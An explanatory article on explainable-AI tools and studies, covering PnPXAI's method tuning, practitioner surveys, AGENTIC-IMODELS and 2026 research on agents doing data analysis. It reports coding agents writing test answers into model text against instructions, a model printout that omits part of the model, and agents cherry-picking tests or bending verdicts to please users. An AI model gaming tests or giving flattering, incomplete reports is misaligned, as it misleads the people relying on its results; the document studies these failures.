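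Next, the software tries different settings for each remaining method and scores the results with a metric. It keeps the best settings and returns the explanations with their scores.

The lookup selects methods that can run on the model, without considering what the user wants to know. Plain gradients, which measure slopes, and Integrated Gradients, which measures contributions, both qualify for any image network. In an example with liver scans, PnPXAI recommends 14 methods, so the user still has to decide which heatmap to believe. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier tool called AutoXAI was meant to fit explanations to the user's task, but only with methods that work on any model, such as LIME and SHAP.

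The lookup table may also be incomplete. It lists only LIME and Kernel SHAP for tabular data, but in another example Kim and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation to a table of 79 medical features.

### Tuning against a doubtful metric

PnPXAI's search for settings has the same form as scikit-learn's grid search:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;M(f,e_\theta)$$

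Here $e_\theta$ is the explanation with settings $\theta$, and $M$ is a metric that replaces scikit-learn's comparison with correct answers. The default metric is ABPC, the area between perturbation curves. The software runs a perturbation test twice, removing features first from the highest score down and then from the lowest score up, and measures the area between the two output curves. (The paper's reference for ABPC leads to a work on fairness measures instead.)

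In the earlier example, $f=5a+3b+2c$, the average drop was 5.75 with $a$ removed first and 4.25 in the reverse order, a gap of 1.5. An explanation that ranked $b$ ahead of $a$ would have a gap of only 0.5, so the search would reject it.

These tests can favour a baseline that matches their own replacement values, so a search over baselines may return the one built into the test. The software would then call that result optimised, and the user would have less reason to question it than an ordinary default. Trying more settings doesn't help, since it gives the search more chances to find one that scores well because of a flaw in the metric.

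The liver example provides some evidence that tuning can help. Kim and colleagues trained a network to detect tumours in CT scans, then compared the heatmaps with outlines of the liver that specialists had drawn. After tuning, the heatmaps of most methods fell more accurately on the liver. LIME and Kernel SHAP improved most, apparently because the search found a better way to divide the image into segments. The improvement is encouraging because the search did not use the outlines. But the researchers counted healthy liver and tumour alike, so a heatmap could score perfectly without touching the tumour. If the network had relied on something outside the liver, a faithful heatmap would have scored badly.

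Kim and colleagues also surveyed 31 developers and researchers who tried PnPXAI on images. They rated their satisfaction with method recommendation at 4.13 on a five-point scale, architecture detection at 4.06, evaluation at 3.97 and tuning at 3.94.

Twenty-seven of them had used explanation methods. Of these, 70% said it was difficult to trust explanations, 51.9% to understand them, and 48.1% to find and apply the methods. PnPXAI deals most directly with the last and least common of these difficulties. The survey did not test whether anyone chose or read explanations better with the software.

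### More tools or better foundations?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should work on foundations before they build more methods. Their survey had 43 respondents, of whom nine used only glassbox models. The other 34 had used post-hoc methods, and 47.1% of them had picked theirs partly because it was popular. They checked the results in various ways, and could name more than one:

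| How they checked whether explanations were correct | Share of 34 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Sanity checks specific to the problem | 38.2% |
| Quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| User study | 11.8% |
| No check | 23.5% |

Most of those who did not check the explanations assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge is better, but an expert can also mistake a plausible explanation for a correct one.

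A tool like PnPXAI might appeal to the 26.5% who said it was unclear how to set a method's parameters. But Moshkovitz and colleagues object that nobody has defined what many of these parameters are supposed to control. LIME's neighbourhood setting, for example, changes the explanation, but it is unclear which property of the explanation it represents. Software can't find the right value for such a setting until someone decides what the setting should achieve.

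The researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify 617 papers on explanation from three major machine-learning conferences. It classified 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve, and 11% as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Errors at that rate could explain small differences between the percentages, but not the gap between 77% and 11%.

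They propose deciding first what task an explanation is for, which properties it needs, how to test it on that task and what people should be able to do with it. They don't ask for a halt to new methods. To the objection that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it, they reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress in better predictions, and that explanation research has no such sign.

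This is a good argument against tuning explanations automatically, since a search needs that signal. But people who have to explain a model today can't wait for general foundations, and 76.5% of the 34 respondents said their method had helped them moderately or significantly. Automation is easier to justify for narrow questions with checkable answers. For example, software can check a counterfactual explanation that an extra €200 of monthly income would reverse a rejection by running the model with that income.

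### Models written for AI agents

The user of a library may also be an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code to complete a task. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* that existing explanation tools suit agents poorly because many produce pictures. They offer instead a set of models with printed descriptions that an agent can read to learn how each model behaves.

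The models are scikit-learn-compatible regressors, which means that they predict numbers and have the usual `fit` and `predict`. They also have `__str__`, the method Python uses to turn an object into text. After fitting a model, an agent can print it and read something like this:

$$y=2.98x_0+1.97x_1+0.03x_2+0.01$$

A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, designed the models by trial and error. It edited a file containing the model, measured how well the new version did, saved the results and tried another idea. Nine such runs produced 467 models.

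Singh and colleagues scored each model in two ways. For accuracy, they ranked its prediction errors on 65 datasets, each cut to at most 1,000 rows and 50 features. For readability, they gave the printed text to GPT-4o and asked questions about the model's behaviour. For the equation above, one question might be what the model predicts when $x_0=2$ and the other features are zero, and the answer is 5.97. There were 200 of these tests in six groups:

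| What the questions ask about | Tests |
|---|---|
| Which features matter | 32 |
| The prediction for a given input | 43 |
| The effect of changing an input | 32 |
| The input needed to reach a given output | 28 |
| The structure of the model | 28 |
| Predictions for more complicated functions | 37 |

The design runs used 43 of the tests, and the researchers kept the other 157 for a final check. The final check proved necessary because some of the evolved models had answers to the 43 tests written into their printed text. The coding agents that produced these models had been told not to do this.

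A model called HingeEBM ranked almost as high for accuracy as TabPFN, a large network trained in advance to handle tables. Their average ranks were 0.19 and 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the best possible. GPT-4o passed 71% of the final tests with HingeEBM's text but only 17% with TabPFN's. Ordinary linear regression was about as readable as HingeEBM, at 69%, but much less accurate.

However, HingeEBM's text doesn't describe the whole model. Its prediction is a sum of two parts:

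$$\hat y=g(x)+h(x)$$

The first part, $g$, is made of straight segments, but the text gives only one slope per feature. The text omits the second part, $h$, an Explainable Boosting Machine that corrects the first part's errors when they are large enough. The text is also headed "Ridge Regression", a simpler method that the model doesn't use.

In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the effect of $x_2$ in the data has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below, but the model's printed equation has a slope of 1.54 everywhere. With $x_2=-2$ and the other features at zero, the equation gives −3.19, while the function behind the data gives −0.6. Singh and colleagues explain that the hidden part of the model captures this bend, so an agent that relied on the printed text could be wrong by about 2.6. The equation is therefore closer to a post-hoc explanation than to a glassbox model. In eight of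 the ten models that the paper highlights, the text is also optimised separately from the predictions.

The 71% also depends on which language model answers the questions. When Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.4, HingeEBM's score fell to 50%. Many models lost points because GPT-5.4 declined to answer when the text lacked the information, whereas GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly. The rankings under GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were still similar, with a correlation of 0.83.

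### Better analyses with the new models

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the models helped agents analyse data. They used BLADE, a benchmark that pairs datasets with research questions and experts' analyses. Four agents worked on 13 datasets, first with standard tools and then with a package of ten evolved models. GPT-4o compared each analysis with the experts' and scored its correctness, completeness and clarity, each out of 10.

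| Agent | Standard tools | With evolved models | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 72.5% |
| Copilot CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 7.9% |

The agents might have improved just because the prompt pointed them to a particular package. To test this, the researchers used the same prompt but named either InterpretML or imodels, another package of interpretable models. Scores for the two Copilot agents then changed by −2.4% to 3.4%, and Codex gained less than 3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the evolved models or their documentation.

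It is less certain that the analyses became more correct. The evolved models print a coefficient for each important feature, which gives an agent more to report. On one dataset about fights between groups of monkeys, this raised the completeness scores of Codex and Claude Code by 2.7 points. No human graded the results. *Quality Without Usefulness* also notes that language models are known to favour longer answers when they act as judges. The gains were smallest for the strongest agent, so today's more capable agents may benefit less.

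### Do agents misread results as people do?

The 2026 studies of this question tested agents on statistical problems, not attribution plots, so their evidence is only indirect. But some of the agents' mistakes are familiar.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, tested Codex on 11 of the BLADE datasets. Each came with a yes-or-no question, which Codex answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran it 100 times on each dataset with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as irrelevant extra columns or a hint about what the user believed. They then ran it another 100 times on data shuffled to remove any relationship between the columns.

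A well-supported yes had to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be reliably above 50, and the answers had to differ clearly from those on the shuffled data. For the second check, the researchers measured how much the two distributions of answers overlapped:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int\min\big(p_{\text{real}}(s),\,p_{\text{shuffled}}(s)\big)\,ds$$

An overlap of 0 means the answers are completely different, and an overlap of 1 means the agent answers the same way whether or not the data contain anything. The limit was 0.2.

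Five datasets passed both checks and six did not. The average answer was no for five of those six, so this result is less bad than it sounds. The sixth, a question about class sizes in Californian schools, had an average on the yes side (55.8) but too much overlap (0.28). A single run could produce a yes for any of the 11 datasets, which is a more practical problem because most users run an agent once.

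Codex sometimes found strong relationships even in the shuffled data. In some runs it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable result. People who looked at SHAP plots only to confirm what they already believed made a mistake similar to the second one. The agents also judged their own reliability poorly. When Rewolinski and colleagues asked a supervising agent how often a repeat analysis would give a more positive answer, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the true frequency, and 0.18 on shuffled data.

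Human analysts are not obviously better than the agent. In an earlier project, 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Rewolinski and colleagues scored 76% of the human reports as answering yes, compared with 86% of the agent's runs, and the human answers varied more.

Agents can also be swayed by the person asking. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post about Codex, describes a study in which a prompt that invited confirmation raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistical analysis but left out some of the rules for judging the results. Similarly, a user who asked an agent to confirm that a model was fair could get correct SHAP scores with a misleading summary.

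An agent's assigned persona can also affect its conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that agents with different models and personas reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents' conclusions tended to match their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with different ideologies.

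The same paper proposes using agents to expose this problem. Many agents analyse the data in different reasonable ways, and the software calculates the share of analyses that would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A large share means the reported result is typical, and a small share suggests it depends on unusual choices.

Developers could run a similar test on agents that read attributions. They could give an agent the census data many times, sometimes with the planted spike at age 38 and sometimes without it, and count how often it reported a fault in each case. An agent that reported a fault equally often with and without the spike would be no use as a reader, however convincing its reports were.
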